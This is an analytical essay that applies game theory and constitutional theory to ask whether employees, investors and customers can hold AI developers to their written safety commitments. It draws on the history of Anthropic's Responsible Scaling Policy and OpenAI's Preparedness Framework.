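Egypt's 1971 constitution shows that a constitution can last without being fair. Its drafters left major questions unresolved, so authoritarians, liberals and Islamists could all accept it. It lasted through four decades of authoritarian rule, then fell in the 2011 uprising. Hardin's theory can explain the collapse, but only in hindsight. Once people saw huge crowds in the streets, each had reason to expect others to join, and acquiescing no longer looked like the only practical choice. Galligan and Versteeg concede that researchers still have to work out when people acquiesce and when they stop.

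The theory may also be true by definition. If a successful constitution simply means one in which officials can govern and people acquiesce, no evidence could show that constitutions succeed for some other reason. Galligan and Versteeg describe the claim as definitional, although Hardin called it "a causal thesis". Evidence could contradict only the part about how hard it is to switch to another order. If Hardin is right, people should abandon an order more readily when they can see a ready-made alternative and switching to it is easy.

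Tom Ginsburg, a legal scholar who contributed to the same book, objects that coordination cannot explain what constitutions contain. Hardin largely accepted this, since he thought there was no best constitution and, in his 1999 book, judged constitutional government by whether it works. Ginsburg prefers to treat a constitution as a contract among the powerful groups that negotiate it. But he uses coordination to explain why everyone else goes along, so his theory supplements Hardin's more than it replaces it.

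Hardin had less patience with people who insisted that the whole society was party to a contract. He told Buarque and Lattman-Weltman that a contract involves a moral expectation that the other side will do its share, and he did not believe that this expectation held large societies together. He recalled that a lawyer reviewing one of his books had described his argument fairly, then said it was wrong because a constitution is a contract.

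### What the written text adds

Hardin gives the constitutional text a small role, while the political scientist Peter Ordeshook, who built on Hardin's work, gives it a larger one. Klochko and Ordeshook start from the problem of too many possible equilibria, which also arises in Weingast's repeated game. They argue that a constitution is a device for selecting one equilibrium.

On this view, it often matters little which rule a constitution contains, as long as it contains one. The United States would probably have survived with 345 members in its House of Representatives instead of 435, or with a three-fifths vote to override a president's veto instead of two-thirds. Having no rule is more dangerous. The Constitution neither allowed nor forbade states to secede, and Klochko and Ordeshook suggest that this contributed to the Civil War. The southern states might have acted differently if the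 text had forbidden secession, and Lincoln might have failed to rally the Union if the text had allowed it. They admit that nobody can test this.

Klochko and Ordeshook advise keeping a constitution short, because people can coordinate only on rules that nearly everyone understands. For example, young people on a bus know that they should give up a seat to an old woman, but they could not follow a version of the rule with age limits, a medical examination and a minimum weight of groceries. Klochko and Ordeshook also recommend drafting a constitution in private but ratifying it after wide public debate, because people need to see that others accept it too.

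They add two warnings that apply to any written promise. The first is that customs usually outlast new documents, so a text that conflicts with how people already behave is likely to fail. The second is that a rule is stable only if no group with the power to abolish it would prefer to do so. A safety framework is therefore stable only as long as it suits the developer's leaders.

### What an AI company's staff are coordinated on

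Employees of an AI developer have an established order to rely on before anyone writes a safety framework. *Constitutions and Blockchains*, a paper on private governance, describes the "law" inside a firm as whatever its central authority says it is. An engineer needs to know which model the team is training, when it is due, who approves the work and what the company's shares may be worth, and colleagues' plans depend on the same information. An engineer who ignores the launch plan will produce work that nobody is ready to use, and will be worse off without anyone having to organise a punishment.

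It is less clear that the same thing happens to a manager who ignores a safety commitment. If the staff are coordinated on the leadership, the product plan and the pay structure, a breach leaves everything they rely on in place. Each employee can disapprove and still find it easiest to keep working, like a citizen who dislikes the government but pays taxes. The convention view then predicts that there may be some complaints and a few resignations, but the work will continue.

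This would change if people could not do their daily work unless the commitment was kept. Suppose the company's release software blocks a model from going to customers until the safety team has entered its test results. A manager who skipped the tests would automatically hold up the engineers, the sales staff and the customers waiting for the model. The commitment would then be part of the pattern that people rely on. The leadership could still order someone to change the software, but the routine would probably constrain a manager more than a pledge that no one needs to consult to do their job.

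Testing whether employees are coordinated on the written commitments or on the leadership would require events that change one but not the other. In one, the leaders openly break a commitment but keep their posts, and the product plan and pay stay the same. In another, someone removes the leaders but the commitments don't change. Employees coordinated on the written commitments should resist in the first case and mostly carry on in the second, while employees coordinated on the leadership should do the opposite. The November 2023 letter, in which most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after its board dismissed the chief executive, bears mainly on the second case.

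Both observations can be misread. Silence after a breach is informative only if the staff knew about the breach and agreed that it was one. Employees who revolt over a leader's dismissal may be doing so because they expect their shares to lose value, so the most informative case would be a dismissal that left their pay secure. Another sign is how staff respond when safety tests run late. They are treating the commitment as part of the plan if they regularly delay the launch to finish the tests, but not if they cut the tests to meet the launch date.

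## How the game changes when the ruler is a company

An AI developer's employees, investors and customers face different payoffs from the citizens in Weingast's game, for three reasons. Most of the harm from a breach falls on other people, many stakeholders profit when the company does, and all of them can leave.

### Who the ruler is

Weingast's ruler is one person, but several people in a company could fill the role. The chief executive usually decides when to release a model, the board can dismiss the chief executive, and founders with enough votes can replace the board. For each commitment, the ruler is whoever can decide to break it. If a chief executive wants to skip a promised test, the board is one of the checks on the ruler if it would object, but if it agrees, it is part of the ruler and only the stakeholders are left to object.

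| Weingast's model | An AI developer |
|---|---|
| Ruler | Whoever can decide to break the commitment |
| Citizens | Employees, investors and customers |
| Transgression, such as seizing property | Breach, such as releasing a model without the promised tests |
| Challenge, such as a tax strike | Refusing work, resigning, withholding capital or cancelling contracts |
| Bribe to the bystander group | A share of the profit from the breach |

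Employees also matter because the company needs them to carry out the breach. In Dragu and Polborn's model of government officials, an official who receives an unlawful order can carry it out badly instead of refusing it. A ruler may therefore prefer a lawful policy that officials carry out well to an unlawful one carried out half-heartedly.

How much effort officials put into an unlawful order depends on how much they expect from each other. In one numerical example, they put 2 units of effort into a lawful order, while an unlawful order has two stable outcomes, one with about 1.9 units and one with about 0.6. Officials who work hard help keep the ruler in power, and a ruler who stays in power can protect them from punishment. Working hard is therefore fairly safe if everyone else does too, but risky if they don't.

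Two of the model's assumptions fit AI companies badly. In the model, officials hold back only because someone may punish them personally after the ruler loses power. California's penalty for breaking a safety framework falls on the developer, so an engineer would need some other reason to hold back, such as their reputation with future employers. Dragu and Polborn also assume that the ruler can't change the legal limits, because human rights law restricts what ordinary law can permit, but a developer can rewrite its own framework.

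### Most of the harm falls on other people

Suppose that skipping a safety test causes $10 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over 100 million people, so that each loses $100. If the developer has 2,000 employees, together they bear $200,000 of the harm, or 0.002%.

That makes employees almost a pure bystander group. Weingast's bystanders help because the victims can help them later, but the strangers whom an unsafe model might hurt have little power to protect an engineer's job or pay. *L*, the engineer's loss if those strangers withdrew their support, is therefore close to zero. If *c* is what the engineer gives up by helping, the required patience *δ* = *c*/(*L* + *c*) is close to 1, and almost nobody is that patient.

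Punishing the developer is also a public good, so people can free ride. If a few hundred engineers force the company to run its tests, the colleagues who kept quiet are safer too.

This calculation leaves out concern for other people, which led some of Cason and Mui's bystanders to resist even when doing so left them worse off. People who join an AI company because they worry about AI may be more willing to make that sacrifice than the average student. Employees would also be among the victims of a large enough catastrophe. Someone who would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of death has a good selfish reason to oppose a breach that adds such a risk. But that person would do even better if colleagues took the risk of opposing it instead.

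### Employees own part of the company

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares. If an early launch would raise the share price by 5%, an engineer with $1 million of shares gives up a $50,000 gain by helping to stop it.

Let *t* be the one-off share of the gains that a bystander forgoes by resisting. Helping now costs *c* + *t*, while the benefit of future protection is still *δL*/(1 − *δ*). The bystander helps if

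*δ* ≥ (*c* + *t*)/(*L* + *c* + *t*).

With *L* at 3 and *c* at 1, the required *δ* was 0.25. If *t* is 2, the required *δ* rises to 0.5. If the bystander also expects to be a victim in only one period in ten, *L* falls to 0.3 and the required *δ* rises to about 0.91.

The same formula applies to investors, who usually invested for a share of the gains, and to customers who want the new model sooner. But *t* can be negative when a decision by the company's leaders would destroy the value of its shares, because employees who reverse it protect their own wealth. If *t* is −1, this offsets what an employee loses by resisting, so even one who gives the future no weight has nothing to lose by joining in. Share ownership therefore makes employees more likely to resist decisions that threaten the company's value and less likely to resist breaches that increase it.

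### Employees can leave

An engineer with an offer from a rival may lose little by resisting, whereas a citizen who joins a failed revolt may have nowhere to go. But the offer lowers only *c*. In the example with shares, cutting *c* to zero lowers the required *δ* only from 0.5 to 0.4, because the engineer still gives up the share gains, *t*. To lower it further, the rival would have to make up for those gains as well.

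An employee's threat to leave can be powerful. In *A Theory of the Firm with Non-Binding Employment Contracts* (Wolinsky 1996), employees have bargaining power because quitting deprives the firm of their work and weakens its position against those who stay. An AI researcher who joins a competitor also hurts the old employer by strengthening that competitor.

But actually leaving can make the next breach easier. Suppose a model needs a team of 100, and a launch fails if 40 of them refuse to work on it. At first, 45 would refuse. Then, after a breach, ten of those 45 resign over several months, and the company replaces them with people who are comfortable with how it behaves. Only 35 would now refuse, so the company can go ahead with the launch. The ten who left may have been the most committed, or they may have had the best job offers. If all 45 had threatened to leave together, they could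 have stopped the launch without anyone having to leave.

### When it makes sense to sign a threat

Whether an employee should join such a threat depends on what many colleagues will do. The economist Gordon Tullock analysed a similar choice in 1971, when he asked why anyone would join a revolution. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) restates his argument. One person's participation affects the outcome only when the two sides are so evenly matched that one more rebel decides it. Otherwise, the revolution succeeds or fails anyway, and a person who stayed at home gets the same government as one who fought.

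A version for employees needs five quantities:

- *π* is the chance that one signature decides the outcome.
- *V* is what success is worth to the employee.
- *q* is the chance that the threat succeeds.
- *s* is a private gain that goes only to signers, and only if the threat succeeds.
- *c* is what a signer loses if it fails.

An employee who cares only about these payoffs should sign if

*πV* + *qs* ≥ (1 − *q*)*c*.

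Tullock's rebels risk injury whether they win or lose. Employees who threaten to resign can stay if the company gives in, so they bear *c* only when the threat fails.

Suppose an engineer is asked to sign a letter demanding that the company delay a model until it has run the tests it promised. The engineer values the delay at $50,000, counting both personal safety and concern for others, and has a 1% chance of casting the deciding signature. Signers get no private gain, and they lose $200,000 in pay and shares if the letter fails. Even with a 90% chance of success, the left side of the rule is $500 (1% of $50,000) and the right side is $20,000 (10% of $200,000), so the engineer doesn't sign. The engineer would sign only if the chance of success were at least 99.75%.

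Suppose the letter instead demands the return of a popular executive whose dismissal threatens the share price. An employee with a lot of shares would gain $500,000 if it succeeded. Each signer also expects to gain $10,000 from the executive's gratitude if it succeeds, and to lose only $20,000 if it fails, because a rival has offered everyone a job. With the same 1% chance of being decisive, the employee should sign if the letter has at least a 50% chance of success. The November 2023 letter at OpenAI resembles this letter more than the one about tests.

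The higher *V* has surprisingly little effect, because the employee multiplies it by 1%. If the rival's job offer also covered the engineer with the letter about tests, *c* would fall to $20,000, but the required chance of success would still be 97.5%. Adding a private gain of $10,000 would lower that to 65%.

A letter about safety may not give its signers that gain. If it succeeds, they still work for the executives they defied, who may pass them over for promotion, and that would make *s* negative. But if a letter brings an executive back, its signers then work for someone who owes them a favour.

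Courtois and colleagues report that the economist Mancur Olson, who wrote about collective action before Tullock, counted acceptance by other members and self-esteem as private rewards too. Olson thought such rewards worked only in groups small enough for members to deal with each other face to face, so they might motivate a safety team of thirty people more than a company of several thousand. Later writers added a sense of duty, which could matter a great deal at a company where many people joined for moral reasons. People who sign out of duty can feel rewarded even if the letter fails.

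As more people sign, the letter becomes more likely to succeed, and each signature usually becomes less likely to decide the outcome. If signers gain personally from success, the growing chance of that gain can persuade more people to sign. The first few signatures are the hardest to get, because the letter looks likely to fail and the leadership can easily single out the signers.

### A workforce that responds as one

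Employees would be in a stronger position if they all responded when the company broke a promise to any one of them. Levin (2002), in *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship*, models a firm that promises its workers rewards no court can enforce. Levin calls the contract multilateral if all the workers stop cooperating when the firm cheats any of them, and bilateral if only the cheated worker stops.

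Suppose it costs a company 5 to keep a promise to its safety team, and the team's future cooperation is worth only 2. If only the safety team would stop cooperating after a breach, the company breaks the promise. Now suppose the company has also made a promise to its product engineers, which costs 5 to keep, and their future cooperation is worth 10. If both groups would stop cooperating after either breach, breaking both promises saves 10 and loses 12, and breaking one saves 5 and still loses 12. The company therefore keeps both. The safety team couldn't have enforced its promise alone, but the company keeps it because a breach would also lose the product engineers' cooperation.

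For this to work, employees must be able to see how the company treats their colleagues and must regard mistreatment of a colleague as a threat to their own prospects. Levin suggests that companies influence both. IBM and Hewlett-Packard long emphasised a broad commitment to job security and faced widespread discontent when they laid people off in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Microsoft, by contrast, gave its long-term temporary workers badges of a different colour and kept them out of company social clubs. The president of an agency that supplied some of them said that people who know a job is temporary don't feel betrayed when it ends.

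The welding manufacturer Lincoln Electric had paid a year-end bonus for over sixty years when it made large losses in 1992. Its managers' main concern was finding the money for the bonus. Its former chief executive explained that "if we didn't pay the bonus, the whole company might unravel." These cases illustrate Levin's theory but don't test it, and all of them involve jobs or pay.

A safety commitment is mainly a promise to outsiders. A breach can leave every employee's pay and job untouched, so it would provoke a general response only if employees saw it as a sign that the leaders might break other promises too. An engineer might reason that leaders who ignore a published safety pledge could also ignore an informal promise about shares. But the engineer could just as easily conclude that they keep their promises to staff even though they break those to the public.

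Levin also explains why a company might not want such a united workforce. When circumstances change, employees may mistake a justified response for a betrayal, and the company could lose everyone's goodwill at once. Companies in unstable industries may therefore prefer to make separate promises to separate groups. AI is a very unstable industry, and a developer that expects to frequently revise its safety framework has a reason to discourage product engineers from treating the framework as a promise to them.

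Levin notes that a union could help employees respond together, but in the model, employees' bargaining power can also weaken the company's incentive to keep its promises. The company keeps them because it would otherwise lose its share of the future gains from the relationship. If employees take most of those gains in higher pay, the company has less to lose when they stop cooperating.

### Why a leader might accept a board with the power of dismissal

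Levin's firm benefits when its workers can punish it, because they then believe its promises and work harder. The economist Roger Myerson makes a similar argument about rulers in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008). A leader needs captains to win a battle for power and promises to pay them afterwards. Once the battle is over, the leader is tempted to keep the money. The captains can foresee this, so they may refuse to fight.

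Myerson compares three arrangements. An absolute leader deals with each captain separately, so only a captain who has been cheated withdraws support. A leader with a weak court brings the captains together, and if one complains of being cheated, none will fight for the leader against the next challenger. With a strong court, the leader falls as soon as the captains lose confidence.

In Myerson's numerical example, a leader with a strong court recruits 30 captains when rivals also have 30. An absolute leader can't credibly recruit anyone once rivals have more than about 12 captains, and a leader with a weak court can't once rivals have more than about 16. Leaders who can be removed are therefore more likely to win power, which gives an ambitious leader a selfish reason to create a body that can depose them.

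A company founder who needs to attract researchers and capital faces the same problem. A board that can dismiss the founder makes the founder's promises more believable. The founder may also need support for longer than the ruler in Myerson's model, who can govern without the captains between battles. An AI developer needs engineers every day and often needs new capital. But if it becomes rich enough to do without new investors, its leaders will have less reason to tolerate a board that can remove them.

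The court protects the leader's supporters but not necessarily anyone else, which is a serious limitation for AI safety. Myerson points out that a leader might cheat people the courtiers regard as outsiders without losing the court's trust. The court enforces other limits on the leader only if its members would see a violation and react as if the leader had cheated one of them. Myerson thinks this is more likely if the leader regularly promised to obey those limits while gathering support.

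An AI developer that recruited researchers by promising to be careful, rather than mainly with pay and access to computing power, has given them some reason to see breaking its safety commitments as breaking a promise to them. The recruitment pitch may matter less as the company grows, because people who join later may have come for other reasons.

### Rights that come with an organisation

Anger alone does not produce collective action. Courtois and colleagues describe the political scientist Samuel Popkin's account of two famines in central Vietnam. The first, around 1900, killed 30,000 people without causing widespread protest. The second, in 1930 and 1931, was less severe but accompanied a revolt. Popkin attributed the difference to organisation, since by 1930 the area had more than 300 Communists who could coordinate the peasants. Courtois and colleagues object that this does not explain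 how the organisers overcame their own free-rider problem.

Research on constitutional rights also suggests that organisations matter. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) tested whether governments respect six political rights better when the constitution includes them. Countries that write down a right may already be more inclined to respect it. To account for this, they used records of constitutional rights since 1946 to estimate each country's general preference for such rights in each year, then compared countries that were about equally likely to adopt a particular right.

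Chilton and Versteeg found that only the rights they call organisational, chiefly the rights to unionise and to form political parties, were associated with better protection in practice. Their later book, which they summarise in *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, adds freedom of religion to the effective rights. They found no such association for free speech, freedom of movement, the prohibition of torture, or rights to education and healthcare.

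Their explanation is that unions, parties and religious groups already exist when a government attacks their rights, and need those rights to operate. Such groups can persuade members that the government has violated their rights, and assure each member that others will protest too. People can speak freely without an organisation, so there may be none ready to defend free speech when the government restricts it.

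The division between individual and organizational rights is debatable. In *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, a review of the book, Linos asks why free speech, education and health count as individual rights when media companies, schools and hospitals often defend them. Chilton and Versteeg's answer is that unions, parties and religious groups hold together because they give their members concrete benefits that outsiders mostly don't get. A group that campaigns against torture has no such benefits to tie the people it protects to the group. The statistical method also can't rule out every other difference between countries. For example, a strong labour movement might win a constitutional right but would have defended its members without one.

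Within an AI developer, the safety team comes closest to an organisation of this kind. Its members know each other, can often recognise a breach before anyone else, and may lose their influence or their jobs if the company breaks its commitments. But the company's leaders appoint the team, pay it and can disband it. A union would be more independent, but its members might care mainly about pay, and it would have a strong reason to defend a safety commitment only if the commitment affected their work.

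The wording of a developer's commitments affects how much an organisation has to defend. A promise that a named team must approve each release gives that team authority its members will want to keep, whereas a promise to "take appropriate care" makes nobody in particular responsible. If the leaders bypass the team, its members have a personal grievance and a clear event to tell their colleagues about. They may still lose. Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which can slow a determined government but can't stop it.

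## Whether a safety commitment can serve as the agreed line

The twenty tenants in the cold building could use 18 degrees as their line because anyone can read a thermometer and the lease left little to argue about. Employees who want to hold an AI developer to a safety commitment have to answer three harder questions: whether the event that triggers the promise has happened, what the company promised to do in that case, and whether an exception applies. They will treat the same act as a breach only if they agree on all three answers.

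Small disagreements on each question can add up to leave too few people to enforce a commitment. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, all of whom would resist a breach if they recognised one, and it takes 600 to stop it. If 95% give the answer that points to a breach on each of the three questions, and their answers are independent, about 857 people give that answer on all three and recognise the breach. If the figure is 80%, only 512 do, too few to stop the company even though a large majority gave that answer on every question. Real answers are not independent, because someone who distrusts the leadership will tend to reject every excuse. If the same 800 people gave that answer each time, there would be enough of them to stop the breach, but each would still have to guess that enough others had recognised it too.

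A commitment therefore works best as the agreed line when it has a visible trigger, a stated consequence and few exceptions. These criteria show only whether people can coordinate on the wording, not whether the commitment is wise.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally included a promise that came fairly close to passing these tests. Anthropic later removed that promise publicly.

### The pause commitment from 2023 to 2025

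In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, with stricter levels for more capable models. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models were about to become too capable for its safeguards. Scaling here means training more capable models. Few consequences would be easier to check, since every engineer would notice whether training had stopped.

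The trigger was weaker. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail but left the later ones, which covered the most dangerous models, largely undefined.

According to Williams and Freund, the first version also had an escape clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate the danger.

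Most people would recognise an extreme emergency, and few expect one in a normal year. But rivals with weaker safeguards are common in a competitive industry, and judging whether their safeguards are "equivalent" requires information that they keep private. From October 2024, an employee who wanted to hold Anthropic to a pause would also have had to win the argument about whether rivals' safeguards were equivalent.

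Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy updates that it broke the first version in small ways. One round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Nobody could dispute the missed deadline, but a three-day delay was too minor for anyone to threaten to resign over. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval to six months in the next version.

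The more important promises were harder to interpret. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, reports in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's own staff were confused about the "ASL-3" security standard. Some believed it was meant to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, while others thought it required less. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first put the standard into effect, it amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to stop. If the company had failed to meet the stricter interpretation before then, its employees would have disagreed about whether it had broken its promise.

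Two months earlier Anthropic had dropped another promise, to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). But the central pledge was still in place. Anthropic opened its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

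The policy did succeed as a focal point for work inside the company. To stop people from tricking Claude into helping with chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic needed help from many teams with different managers and priorities. Karnofsky thinks the company would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy, which made it common knowledge that the leadership wanted this done. This is the kind of coordination Hardin describes, in which staff and leaders want the same thing, so it is weak evidence that staff would use the policy against leaders who had changed their minds.

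### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It newly separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards moved into the second category, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The new Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Version 3.0 did not lower any safeguard already in use.

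| Version | What Anthropic promised about pausing | Main exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind | An "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Not to train or release models without adequate safeguards | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay highly capable models in two scenarios | Anthropic is clearly ahead, or all relevant rivals can show strong safety measures |
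| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, and to "strongly consider pausing" in other cases | The same |

Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

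Karnofsky's argument about incentives matters more for the theory. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down unilaterally, which could have been "extremely damaging to the company". Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments.

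Any commitment of this form has the same weakness. To deter a breach, the threat of punishment has to outweigh *G*, the developer's gain from the breach, which here includes everything it saves by not pausing. A promise to stop for years sets a very clear consequence, but it makes *G* huge, and the developer itself decides whether the trigger has occurred. The more drastic the promised response, the more tempted the developer is to find that the trigger hasn't occurred, and the harder it is for others to trust that finding.

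Karnofsky also argued that if Anthropic had waited to amend its commitment until the pause was due, other developers would have learned that such commitments "can be scrapped as soon as they're sufficiently inconvenient". That may be right, but developers could draw much the same lesson from an early amendment.

### A broken promise or a permitted change

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. They said people had relied on the pause commitment when deciding whether to work for the company or how much to trust it, and that staff had cited the commitment to answer sceptics. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

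Karnofsky writes that the policy always allowed revisions. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund add that the company failed to correct it.

Their verdict is mixed. They first reacted badly, chiefly because a company without a pause commitment is more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. Releasing such a model against the old policy would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They doubt the reaction would be the same if the company published an admission that the risk was high and gave its reasons for going ahead anyway. But they had never thought a pause very likely. They came to prefer that Anthropic say honestly what it would do rather than make a promise it wouldn't keep, and they valued the new goals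 and published risk assessments. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments and offer nothing in return.

These disagreements make it hard to punish a company for an amendment it has announced. Three engineers might all be unhappy about version 3.0 for different reasons. One thinks Anthropic broke a promise. Another thinks the company was entitled to change its policy but chose badly. The third agrees that it broke a promise but thinks keeping it would have been worse. That was roughly the view of Habryka, who thought the old policy unworkable and still wanted Anthropic held to account. An organiser who wants all three to sign a letter has to choose between demanding the old text back, an apology or a better new text, and at least one engineer will refuse to sign whichever version is chosen.

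A secret breach causes a different problem. If a company skips a promised test and hides it, its employees may never find out. If they do, the concealment settles much of the argument over whether it was a breach, because a company that believed it had complied would have had little reason to hide what it did. With version 3.0, Anthropic published the text and its reasons on the same day, so everyone knew what it had done and could argue only about whether it counted as a breach.

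An early amendment also removes the promise before the danger it was meant to address appears. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic published a risk assessment of the model anyway, so the public lost little information at the time. Opponents of the amendment could point only to a possible dangerous release in the future.

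England's Bill of Rights dealt with a similar difficulty. People who disagreed about a particular law could still agree that the king had no right to suspend it. A safety framework can also set rules for its own amendment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

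That procedure is a usable line but a permissive one, because an amendment that follows it breaks no rule, even if Anthropic gives the public no notice. If any weakening took effect only after six months, employees would have time to find out what their colleagues thought, and a company that acted on the weaker rule before then would be in obvious breach. The delay would have to cover changes to the delay itself, or the company could repeal it first. It would also slow sensible corrections, so Karnofsky, who wishes version 3.0 had come much sooner, would presumably object.

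Williams and Freund suggest other rules that outsiders could check more easily than a judgement about risk, such as a minimum budget or staffing level for the safety goals, or board approval before Anthropic releases a model above a certain capability level. Weingast calls limits of this kind "structure-and-process" limits.

### How employees, investors and customers responded

There is no record of an organised sanction against Anthropic for version 3.0. No staff letter threatened resignations, no group of investors withheld money or publicly demanded the old text back, and no customers organised a boycott. Individuals may still have left, turned down a job or bought from another company because of the change.

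Employees knew the change was coming. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, said that early discussion of something like the new policy was widely accessible to staff from January 2025, and that even more of them had been able to see drafts for at least three months. Thomas felt something like grief for the spirit of the first version but considered the new one a substantial improvement. If many colleagues agreed, they had no wish to punish anyone for the change.

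The employees' silence fits several explanations equally well. They may have agreed with the change, or disliked it but seen no breach. They may have seen a breach but expected too few others to act. Those with shares also stood to gain if the company avoided a long pause. The February 2026 change was an amendment rather than a plain violation, so it is a poor test of whether employees would defend a written commitment against their leaders.

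The most visible organised criticism that year came later, from outsiders. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site, reports that the Future of Life Institute published a statement on 18 November 2026 condemning Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. The institute campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival developer xAI. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, urged people to think about the dangers before buying Anthropic's shares, which were due to start trading the next day. The statement put pressure on Anthropic's reputation, but it criticised the company's whole direction, and signing it took no labour, money or custom away from the company.

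### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Version 3.0 replaced the general pause commitment with promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, provided it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. This obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic promises to match their overall level of protection and to delay its own models until it does. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

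An employee who suspects a breach would need to know how close rival laboratories are to a comparable model, how good their safety arguments are, and what Anthropic's leaders believe about both. Anthropic warns that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. Outsiders will have even less information. These promises are therefore much worse than the 2023 commitment as lines for stakeholders to enforce.

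Conditional commitments may still help developers coordinate. A tenant who says "I'll withhold rent if eleven others do" has made a conditional promise that could help start a strike. Likewise, a developer that would accept a delay if its competitors did can try to reassure them by saying so. Anthropic hopes that such promises will help prevent a race to the bottom. This can work only if rivals want the same thing and can prove what they are doing. Karnofsky doubts that the first condition holds, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity.

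By contrast, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the reduction publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

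OpenAI's clause, like Anthropic's second version, starts from a high standard that the company may lower, whereas Anthropic's version 3.0 starts from a lower standard that the company may raise. Starting high helps stakeholders because the company has to act to use the exception, and OpenAI has to announce it, which gives people an event to respond to. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards without an announcement, employees could call that a breach without knowing anything about the rival. They would find it much harder to challenge OpenAI's judgement that overall risk had not increased. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can leave its safeguards as they are by concluding that the conditions for raising them do not apply, and there may be no event for stakeholders to respond to.

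### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

The later revisions of 2026 kept this structure. In April, Anthropic stated explicitly that it could still pause whenever it thought best. In the current text, it promises to "strongly consider" pausing, which a developer can do without actually pausing.

Anthropic also kept redefining its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in what AI can do, not researchers' productivity. In July, it excluded cases where progress was much faster than it would have been without AI tools but was still steady or slowing overall. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

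It is unclear even when Anthropic reached the threshold. On 5 November the evaluation organisation METR, which had privileged access to Anthropic's data, judged that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). On 9 November Anthropic reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November it told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Even so, a trigger that needs this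 much explanation is far from a measurement that everyone would read the same way.

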